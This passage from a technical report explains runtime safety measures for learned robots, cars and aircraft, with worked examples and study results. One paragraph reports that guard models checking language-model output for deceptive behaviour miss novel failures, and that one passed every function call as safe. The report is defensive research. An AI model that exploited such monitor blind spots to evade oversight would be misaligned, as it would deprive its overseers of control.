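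The researchers then made 78 runs and disturbed the robot in 63 of them, for example by pushing it, adding weight, disabling a motor or delaying its signals. The monitor detected 89% of these disturbances and raised fewer false alarms than older methods applied to the same recordings. Only 15 runs were undisturbed, too few to establish how often it would raise a false alarm in ordinary use. The test also did not measure how many falls the monitor prevented, and the researchers chose the disturbances themselves.

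The simulation had far more runs, which made it possible to limit the monitor to false alarms in at most 0.5% of undisturbed runs. Under this limit, the monitor caught 67% to 75% of the disturbances, depending on the task. The best older method caught 30% to 44%, although its overall score for telling disturbed from undisturbed runs seemed good (0.77, where 0.5 is chance). That score averages over all thresholds, including many that would stop the robot constantly.

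Robots that work from camera images are harder to monitor. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports tests of monitors that read a robot model's internal values. In a task at a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. In a task with two cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six at the second cup. It missed all four at the first cup because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. Although the samples are tiny, it is informative that the monitor missed a whole type of failure.

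A monitor can also become outdated. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares a fixed monitor with one that keeps learning while real robots work, after unannounced changes. Given one failed and one successful run, the fixed monitor rated the failed run as riskier 75.5% of the time, and the learning monitor 85.0%. The two performed equally well just after a change, and the learning monitor did better only as it received data on which runs had failed. Learning from failures this way is acceptable when a robot drops a block, but not when a car crashes.

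The evidence is thinner for road vehicles. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors for an automated vehicle, one that compares the outputs of different perception models and one that checks for unfamiliar scenes. Both flagged the kinds of problem they were built for, but the researchers assessed them only qualitatively and one at a time. They had not yet tested whether an alarm would switch the vehicle safely to its fallback, or run tests on public roads.

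### Assumptions that cannot be checked before deployment

All these percentages cover only the unfamiliar inputs that researchers thought to test. The National Academies conclude that monitors for novelty and the operating domain rest on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. The main assumption is that the training data vary in every important way in which future inputs will be new.

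Collecting the data is the first difficulty in testing a novelty detector. Suppose the delivery robot's developers photograph sofas, ladders and burst rubbish bags on pavements. It then makes sense to train the robot on the photographs, but after that the objects are no longer novel to it. The developers can hold some photographs back as a test, but this only measures how well the detector handles objects they already know of.

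The National Academies describe a way to estimate how well a detector will find unfamiliar objects. Engineers train it with a growing number of known novelties, measure how well it finds the ones they held back, and extend the curve. In an invented example, it might find 60% after training with ten kinds of odd object, 70% with 20 and 80% with 40, which would suggest about 90% with 80. The estimate is valid only if the known novelties are a fair sample of those the robot will meet. If they all stick up from the pavement, the curve gives no information about wet concrete, and collecting more upright objects will not reveal the mistake.

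A monitor for the operating domain is easier to test, because developers know which conditions they excluded and can collect images of fog, darkness and snow. The National Academies suggest having independent teams decide what to collect, so that one team's omission does not affect both the training and the test. But the resulting error rate is reliable only if those images represent all the ways the system can leave its domain.

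Setting the threshold statistically does not remove the problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its calibration limits false alarms but cannot guarantee that the monitor detects failures, or that it raises no alarm when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. Either guarantee would require assumptions about those conditions or examples of failures to use in calibration.

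Developers can gather some of the missing evidence after deployment. The National Academies want them to collect the novelties that systems encounter, retrain the models and adjust how the systems respond. This can only work for novelties that a person or a system notices. If the monitor accepts a strange image and nothing bad happens, the image may never reach the developers.

### When a rejection is cheap

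An imperfect monitor can still be useful. If it stops half of the errors and each false alarm does little harm, it improves the system, even if nobody can predict exactly what share of errors it will catch.

The runway figures allow a rough calculation of when this holds. Let R be the cost of rejecting an image and H the cost of acting on a wrong output, and assume that acting on a correct output costs nothing. The average cost per image is then

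- 0.202H with no monitor,
- 0.105H + 0.408R with all three monitors,
- R with the detector switched off.

The monitors are useful only if H is between about 4.2 and 5.6 times R. Below that range, it is better to trust every output, and above it, it is better not to use this detector at all. In a landing, acting on a wrong position could be thousands of times worse than discarding an image. The calculation treats each image separately, while a real system would combine many images with other instruments. But it suggests that a monitor like this cannot make an unreliable detector safe and needs to be paired with a model that is already right nearly all the time.

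Rejecting an input does little harm when the system can wait, look again or ask. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead. It can slow down and move closer, which takes a few seconds and may let the camera recognise the object. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a similar case in a packing task on a real robot. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the three it missed would also have happened without it. The robot recovered from 13 of those 15 by following prepared routines. The monitor never triggered an unnecessary recovery, and 35 of the 40 trials ended successfully.

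*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests guard models, which check a language model's output for harmful or deceptive behaviour. A guard trained on certain kinds of failure often misses new kinds. One had learned to classify all function calls as safe. Adding an out-of-distribution detector to a small guard worked better than using a guard 20 times as large without one. The failures were absent from the guards' training data but may have appeared in the much larger text collections used to train the underlying models. A fairly high number of false alarms may be tolerable if an alarm only sends a conversation to a person for review.

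A rejection can do serious harm when stopping is dangerous or when nothing else can do the job. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a harmless shadow may be hit from behind. A humanoid robot cannot safely cut its motors in mid-stride, and Munn and colleagues prepared a controlled fall as one response to an alarm. An aircraft low on its approach needs a pilot or another landing aid that can take over within seconds.

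Rejections also tend to cluster in time. In severe fog, the runway OOD monitor rejected 95% of images, so retrying a moment later would probably fail too. The fallback would then have to handle the whole approach in fog, which may also limit the pilot's view.

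## Restricting individual actions with envelopes, shields and filters

A learned policy, the component that chooses actions, may propose anything. A safety filter replaces a proposal with a permitted action only if the proposal would break a limit. A monitor that rejects a model's output, by contrast, does not specify what the system should do next.

Engineers build such filters in three main ways. A safety envelope sets limits on quantities such as speed and distance and lets the policy act freely within them. A shield determines which actions are safe in each state and blocks the rest. A control barrier function measures how far the system is from danger and limits how fast that margin may shrink. All three leave the learned policy controlling the task, whereas a backup controller replaces it.

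These checks have to be automatic. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that waiting for a person to approve each decision often removes the reason for using machine learning, which is chosen partly for its speed.

### A safe following distance

The best-known safety envelope for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

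The first rule requires a minimum following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at speed v₁ and the front car at v₂, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, with deceleration B. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it is still accelerating at a rate a during that time, so it covers

v₁ρ + ½aρ²

and reaches a speed of v₁ + aρ. It then brakes with deceleration b and covers a further

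(v₁ + aρ)² / (2b)

before it stops. Meanwhile the front car travels v₂² / (2B). The gap at the start must make up the difference:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The calculation compares only where the cars stop, but they also must not collide before then. The proof assumes the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Under this assumption, once their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

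As an illustration, if two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the gap becomes smaller, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this procedure never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B.

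If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the rear car can hit it. A designer could assume a higher B, but that increases the required gap. With no upper limit on B, the gap would have to be about 65 m, as if the front car were standing still, which would disrupt normal traffic. The Mobileye team therefore wants regulators to set reasonable values.

A car can apply the rule to each surrounding car separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. When two cars drive towards each other, both have to brake, so the minimum distance is the sum of their stopping distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for both directions of travel.

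RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. The guarantee covers only the driving decision and assumes that the hardware and software work without error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this nominal safety.

### Allowed actions in each state

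A shield needs a rule and a model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes "no collision ever occurs" as

□ ¬COLLIDE

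where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not".

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. It looks for states from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines the allowed actions in a state as those after which the system can still do this.

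Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a kerb and must never reach it. The designers divide the pavement into cells and give the robot speeds of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step the robot may brake, which lowers its speed by one, or hold its speed (speeding up is possible only below the maximum). It then moves that number of cells. On wet ground, the environment may push a moving robot one cell further. For a robot at speed 2, the algorithm produces this table:

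| Cells to the kerb | Allowed on dry ground | Allowed on wet ground |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hold or brake | Hold or brake |
| 5 | Hold or brake | Brake |
| 4 | Hold or brake | Brake |
| 3 | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | Brake | Nothing is safe |
| 1 | Nothing is safe | Nothing is safe |

On dry ground, a robot three cells from the kerb could hold its speed for one more step and still be one cell short of it. The shield forbids this because braking in the next step would be too late. The shield must check further ahead than the next collision because a check for immediate collisions would detect the problem only when no safe action remained.

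The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and correct only unsafe choices. Either way, the guarantee depends on the model of the environment, not on how the policy works or how well it has learned. The model may be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do. If the ground is wet and the shield uses the dry column, it will let the robot enter states with no safe action.

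Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. They report that shielded policies did at least as well as unshielded ones. This is plausible because a shield blocks actions that would have failed anyway. The result would not hold for a shield whose model of the environment is much too pessimistic.

### The smallest correction

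Cells and steps suit a shield, but a robot's position and speed change continuously. A control barrier function h(x) assigns a safety margin to every state x. The state is safe if h is zero or more. The system moves according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the action, f describes how the state changes without it, and g describes the action's effect. The filter accepts an action only if

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

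Here ∇h is the gradient of h, and the first two terms sum to the rate at which the margin changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. A system may therefore lose margin quickly when the margin is large, but the permitted rate of loss approaches zero as the margin does.

If the policy proposes an action u₀ that breaks this condition, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to it:

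minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to the condition above.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 1 m from obstacles, so that h = d − 1, where d is the distance in metres. Let α(h) be 0.5h. If the robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle with speed v, the margin shrinks at the rate v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d − 1)

At 3 m from the obstacle, the forward speed cap is 1 m/s. If the policy outputs 1.8 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A robot that starts at 3 m and always drives at the cap slows down as it approaches. After two seconds it is about 1.7 m from the obstacle, and it never gets closer than 1 m.

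This result assumes that the robot starts at least 1 m away and that the obstacle stays still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the margin shrinks at 1 m/s even if the robot doesn't move, so the cap at 3 m falls to zero.

The robot must also be able to slow down as fast as the cap falls. At 1 m/s, this rule requires a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². If ice limits the robot's deceleration to 0.3 m/s², no action can satisfy the rule. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with limited actuators and an uncertain state together. It proves safety by ensuring that at least one safe way of controlling the system remains available.

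### A correct filter with the wrong distance

If the obstacle is 3 m away but the robot's perception reports 5 m, the filter still applies its formula correctly. It computes 0.5 × (5 − 1) and allows 2 m/s, twice the cap for the true distance.

If perception keeps overestimating the distance by 2 m, the cap at a true distance d is 0.5(d + 1). A robot driving at this cap enters the 1 m margin after about 1.4 seconds at 1 m/s and hits the obstacle after about 2.8 seconds at 0.5 m/s. If perception misses the obstacle, the filter has no distance from which to calculate a cap, so it sets none.

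Designers can subtract the largest error they expect from the reported distance. With an allowance of 2 m, the cap for a reported 5 m is 0.5 × (5 − 2 − 1), which restores the correct 1 m/s. But when the reading is accurate, the robot stops 3 m from every obstacle and may be unable to pass anyone on a narrow pavement. Without an allowance, if perception overestimates distances by at most 0.4 m, the robot may come 0.4 m inside its 1 m margin, which leaves at least 0.6 m to the obstacle. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) presents a filter that lets designers calculate, from a bound on the error alone, whether the original limit holds or by how much the system might exceed it.

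Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared several such allowances in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. For each filter and noise setting, they ran 1,000 simulations of a four-rotor drone that had to fly past an obstacle with a biased estimate of its own state.

| Filter | Collisions at noise 0.1 | Collisions at noise 0.3 | Timeouts at noise 0.3 | Average time to goal at noise 0.3 | Computing time per step |
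|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed allowance, larger setting | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Action must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the drift only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned allowance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

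The standard filter worked almost perfectly when errors were small but allowed a collision in more than one flight in six when they were larger. Requiring an action to be safe for every possible state prevented collisions, though it can leave a vehicle unable to choose an action. If the obstacle might be slightly to the left or to the right, no single turn works for both positions.

The researchers developed the last two filters in the table. One takes the worst case only for the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the action, and uses the estimated state for the rest. It can then check whether the chosen action is safe for every state within the error bound. The other replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. The network first learns to imitate the calculation, then learns from simulated flights when it can be less cautious. This filter was faster and had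 no collisions, but it has no formal guarantee.

Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in three of ten runs with a standard filter and in none of ten with the learned filter. Ten safe runs are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also set the error bound to cover both errors, but an unfamiliar scene could produce an error that exceeds the bound.

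### Changing the rule with the context

A single fixed rule is unsafe in some conditions unless it is set for the worst ones. Designers can instead cap the robot's speed with v ≤ k(d − m) and change k and m with the context. The margin m sets how close the robot may come. A smaller k makes it slow down earlier and brake more gently, since the deceleration it needs is k times its speed. The values below are illustrative.

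| Context | k (per second) | m | Cap at 3 m | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground, no load, adults only | 0.5 | 1 m | 1 m/s | All of those below |
| Wet ground | 0.25 | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | Moisture sensor |
| Children nearby | 0.5 | 2 m | 0.5 m/s | Camera model, or a map of schools |
| Heavy load | 0.4 | 1 m | 0.8 m/s | Scale under the cargo box |
| Wet ground, children and a heavy load | 0.25 | 2 m | 0.25 m/s | All of those above |

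Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise suggest different RSS parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow. In the earlier car example, if rain reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² and the other values stay the same, the minimum distance rises from about 40 m to 59 m.

Some of these signals depend on learned perception. If the camera model misses a child, the filter applies the margin for adults. It is safer for the robot to apply the stricter rule by default and relax it only when it has good evidence that it can.

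A sudden rule change can also put the robot outside its limits. Suppose it is 1.5 m from a group of people when the camera model recognises a child among them. The required distance jumps to 2 m and the speed cap becomes 0.5 × (1.5 − 2), or −0.25 m/s, so the robot would have to back away. The barrier function's guarantee does not cover this case because it applies only if the robot starts at or beyond the required distance. Designers can reduce the problem by changing the rule early, for instance at the edge of a school zone.

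Manheim calls limits that change with the context "dynamic safety envelopes". He places them between provable limits such as RSS and fixed rules of thumb, such as the price-movement limits that stock exchanges use to interrupt a crash. Automated systems would detect changes in conditions, and people could help to set new limits at their own pace without approving every action. The approach lacks the proof that RSS offers, but it can work where nobody has a complete model of the system.

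### Shields for uncertain perception

An ordinary shield looks up the allowed actions for the current state, so it needs to know that state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) considers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a learned model. Conformal prediction is used to get a set of possible positions from the model instead of a single one, and the shield allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

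If the set contains two neighbouring positions, "straight ahead" may be safe for both, but if it contains positions near the left and right edges, one may require a right turn and the other a left turn, which leaves no allowed action. Scarbro and colleagues call this state "stuck". They show that shields can lead to it even with perfect perception, and suggest ending autonomous control when it happens.

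They also prove how risk accumulates. With perfect perception, a safe start and no stuck states, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

where λ is the risk the shield accepts for each action. If λ is 0.1%, the bound is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. The real risk may be far lower, but a shield that accepts a small risk at every step guarantees little over a long journey. With imperfect perception, the team measured safety by analysing a model of the whole taxiing system. The conformal shield lowered the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with shields that assumed perfect perception.

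Changing the policy can break the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on, even with the same weather and runway, because the aircraft then visits different positions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each true state, so the estimates do not depend on how often the aircraft visits each state. For example, if the model classified two of 100 images taken near the left edge as "centre", the true rate of that error is between about 0.2% and 7%, with 95% confidence.

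The shield combines these ranges with a known model of the aircraft's movement to track every probability distribution over positions that fits the observations so far. It allows an action only if the action is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of these distributions. For instance, if an action must be at least 95% likely to be safe and the distributions give probabilities between 90% and 97%, the shield blocks it.

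On four test problems, this shield and its variants were safer than earlier methods. The version with a guarantee required too much computation for the largest problems, and a faster version based on sampling does not have the same guarantee. Both assume that the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. The ranges account for the uncertainty of estimating from a limited number of images, but if fog raises an error rate from 2% to 40%, a range that ends at 7% no longer contains it.

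### Filters that use a learned world model

The motion of a toppling stack of blocks is hard to describe with equations, so some robots use a learned world model, which compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how these will change after an action. A safety filter can use the predictions to estimate the best outcome the robot could still achieve after a proposed action. If even that outcome is too close to failure, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it can identify.

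The world model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car. The model's training data never showed the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the action.

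One filter treats an action as dangerous if an ensemble of predictors disagrees too much about its result. In a test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
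| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| World model and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| World model and total uncertainty, including random variation | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The disagreement filter halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the robot's actions, and the robot still failed in one attempt in five. A second filter, which also reacted to ordinary randomness, led to slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished attempts. Counting only failures would make the second filter look better, but the robot completed fewer tasks with it than with no filter.

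Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction on familiar data, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers. They state that they cannot guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Predictors can also agree when they are all wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement score was no higher inside this area than outside, and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Another earlier filter checked whether its estimates of danger were consistent with each other. They remained consistent for several steps after the car began to slide, because they all came from the same mistaken model.

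Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's error at each step by comparing the predicted state with the one inferred from the new camera image. It then considers all states within a certain distance of the next prediction and judges the action by the worst of them. Adaptive conformal prediction, the method Lin and colleagues used, keeps adjusting this distance based on recent errors. In the slippery area, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

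The team also tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed. When the team gave the world model camera images that were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best older filter. When they jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the disagreement filter also did well, probably because the movement was so unusual. In a separate simulation with faulty timing, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures but often stopped the robot completely. The new filter completed the most tasks, although it too left more unfinished than before.

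Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the real error exceeds the distance the filter allows for, but the limit is loose. With the settings for the tomato task, the formula for a ten-second run at 15 steps per second gives

0.20 + 0.25 + 17/150 ≈ 0.56

With a probability of at least 75%, the error exceeds the allowance in at most 56% of steps. The measured results are much better than this bound. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter can break that assumption by making the robot recover in ways that are absent from the calibration data. The researchers say their filter offers no formal guarantee of safety.

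### Testing the guarantees on a pane of glass

Suppose two workers carry a large pane of glass across the pavement. The delivery robot's training data contain nothing like it, and its camera model estimates that the nearest obstacle is 5 m away, when the glass is 3 m away.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes about perception | Does the assumption survive the glass? |
|---|---|---|---|
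| RSS | The system does not hit whatever is in front of it | Correct distances and speeds | No |
| Ordinary shield | The system never enters an unsafe state | The current state is known | No |
| Conformal shield | The true state is in the predicted set with a chosen probability | New images are interchangeable with the calibration images | No |
| Interval shield | Each allowed action has a minimum probability of being safe | True error rates lie within the estimated ranges | Only if the ranges happen to include errors this frequent |
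| Standard barrier function | The margin never falls below zero | The true state is known | No |
| Barrier function with an error allowance | The margin never falls below zero if a check of the chosen action succeeds | The error stays within a known bound | Only if the bound is at least 2 m |
| Disagreement between predictors | Few false alarms in familiar situations | New runs resemble the calibration runs | No, though the predictors may happen to disagree |
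| Observed prediction error | A limit on how often the error exceeds the allowance | New runs resemble the calibration runs, and the camera reveals the error | No, if the camera repeats the same mistake |

The filter that measures prediction errors is the only one designed to detect when its model has become wrong, but it can compare predictions only with perception's output. If the camera model overestimates the distance to the glass by 2 m in every image, the estimated distance shrinks exactly as predicted while the robot approaches, so the measured error stays near zero. In the slippery area, by contrast, the images showed the car moving further than the filter's model had predicted.

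Assumptions about the machine itself are more robust. An unfamiliar image does not change the robot's braking force or stopping distance, and engineers can measure both on a test track. A filter therefore protects best when the scene has been perceived correctly but the policy proposes a bad action.

Guarding against perception errors as well requires information from another source. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. Their target is at most one fatality in a billion hours of driving. Showing this by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles. If two systems each miss something dangerous once in about 32,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will make such an error in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The team says validating this kind of design would take only about 100,000 hours of recorded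 driving.

The calculation is wrong if the same object causes both systems to fail. A camera and a laser scanner may both miss the pane of glass, because light passes through it. An ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it, since glass reflects sound.

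## Switching to a simpler backup controller

The Simplex architecture takes control away from the learned policy for as long as necessary, whereas a safety filter corrects single actions and leaves the policy in control. It combines a high-performance controller, which may be learned, with a simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out new control software on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks.

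This approach is attractive because engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are simple enough to verify. If both work, engineers should need much less evidence about the learned controller itself.

### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable region as a set of safe states within which the backup can keep the system indefinitely. A delivery robot heading towards a kerb 10 cm away at 1.5 m/s is outside this region because it can't brake in time to stay on the pavement.

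Suppose the robot's backup simply brakes with deceleration b. At speed v and distance d from the kerb, the robot is recoverable if v²/(2b) ≤ d. The monitor makes a new decision only once every T seconds, however, so it has to check where the robot will be at the next one. If the learned controller proposes an acceleration a, it may keep control only if

d − (vT + ½aT²) ≥ (v + aT)² / (2b)

The left side is the distance remaining after one period, and the right side is the distance the robot will then need to stop.

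Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s with a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s², can brake at 2 m/s², and is checked by the monitor every 0.1 seconds. The robot could stop within 0.56 m now, but the monitor has to switch with about 0.80 m remaining. A monitor that checked only the current state would let the robot continue at 0.70 m, and by the next decision the robot could no longer stop in time. If decisions were half a second apart, the monitor would have to switch at about 1.9 m.

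A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable region by the most that the state could change in one period, and to switch whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This takes less computation but switches earlier than necessary. With a top speed of 2 m/s, the robot's safety margin could shrink by up to 0.3 m in 0.1 seconds. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would then switch to the backup controller 0.36 m from the kerb, although the full prediction would let it use the learned controller to within 0.15 m.

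Few machines have a recoverable region simple enough to write in one line. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find the region by proving mathematically that the backup never lets the system reach an unsafe state. Other methods involve finding a quantity, similar to energy, that the backup always reduces. The monitor switches too early if the estimated region is too small, and too late if it is too large.

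Switching controllers suddenly may jerk the machine. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, object that mixed commands are hard to prove safe because they can cancel each other out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, an equal mix of their commands drives the machine straight into the post.

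### A pendulum that a network keeps upright

Nesti and colleagues built two systems. In one, a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pole hinged to its end, and the controller has to keep the pole balanced upright. The state consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and how fast each is changing. Ordinary position sensors measure the angles, so the system needs no learned perception.

The learned controller is a small neural network with 769 adjustable values, trained in simulation. The backup is a conventional controller that pushes back in proportion to the error. To estimate which states the backup can recover, the team fitted the largest possible ellipsoid inside the recoverable region. The monitor then calculates an instability index

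xᵀPx

where x is the state and the matrix P describes the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching, as the two light thresholds do for the daylight robot. The monitor also switches to the backup if the network's latest command is too old.

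In a test run published by Nesti and colleagues, somebody pushed the pendulum hard and the network's commands made it less stable. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. They do not report how many such pushes the system recovered from.

Their monitor checks the current state without predicting the next one. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, since a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state the backup cannot recover. They left it out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the full region from which the backup can recover, and they never saw the problem occur. The backup also recovered every time in simulations that started at the ellipsoid's edge and varied the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, which is reassuring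 but doesn't provide the guarantee.

Timing was also tight. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip from the backup's part of the computer to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the controller needs a new command every 4 milliseconds.

### A rover in a corridor

The team's other system is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a 20-metre course with two bends. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead and at 45° to either side. A neural network computes a speed and a turning rate from these three distances, and a camera detects the code that marks the end of the course.

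No formula covered everything that might go wrong in the corridor, so the team defined three zones by distance from obstacles. The safe controller caps the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The team set these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

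The tests covered three kinds of danger:

- The team ordered the rover to drive at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. The zones slowed it and stopped it in time.
- Somebody threw a cardboard box into its path. The monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two laser scans.
- A simulated attacker doubled the network's output, allowing it to request 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The rover weaved and entered the outer zones several times, but the speed caps held and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

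The last result is weaker than it looks because the safety of the side zones depended on the behavior of the untrusted controller. The team kept these zones small to avoid many needless stops in a corridor 2 m wide, partly on the grounds that the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. This no longer held during the simulated attack. The rover avoided the walls, but the team validated its zones at full speed only for obstacles straight ahead.

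Both systems run the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on the same computer. This separation matters because, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating system crash that takes down the monitor or the backup removes that protection. The drawback of separation is that the rover's safety functions needed two processor cores, and the team had to rework the connection between the virtual machines several times before it was fast and reliable.

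### Dependability cages

Stopping and waiting for a person is also the usual fallback in a "dependability cage", a set of monitors around an automated driving system. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for a parcel van that follows a postman on his round. The cage calculates a safe zone from the van's speed and steering angle and uses laser scanners to check whether anything is inside it. It also checks whether the camera images are sharp. If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop, and only a safety driver can release it, usually from a remote control centre.

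The remote driver can steer the van, let it resume, or let it continue slowly with a smaller safe zone. In the project's scenario, the van stops at a narrow passage because the walls are inside its safe zone, and the driver chooses the slower mode to get it through. The backup therefore relies on the driver's judgement and on the data link to the van.

On a test track, the researchers drove a full-size vehicle toward stationary obstacles at about 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the settings until the vehicle always stopped at least 1 m short of them, and filtered the laser data until it could circle the track without needless stops. Both results therefore come from a system tuned to its own test. They did not run the whole delivery scenario on the track or measure performance with moving obstacles.

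### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out an architecture for drones. An input manager first rejects impossible values in the data, such as a compass reading of more than 360°. A "complex function", which may be learned, normally supplies the output, but a safety monitor can trigger a switch to one or more "recovery functions".

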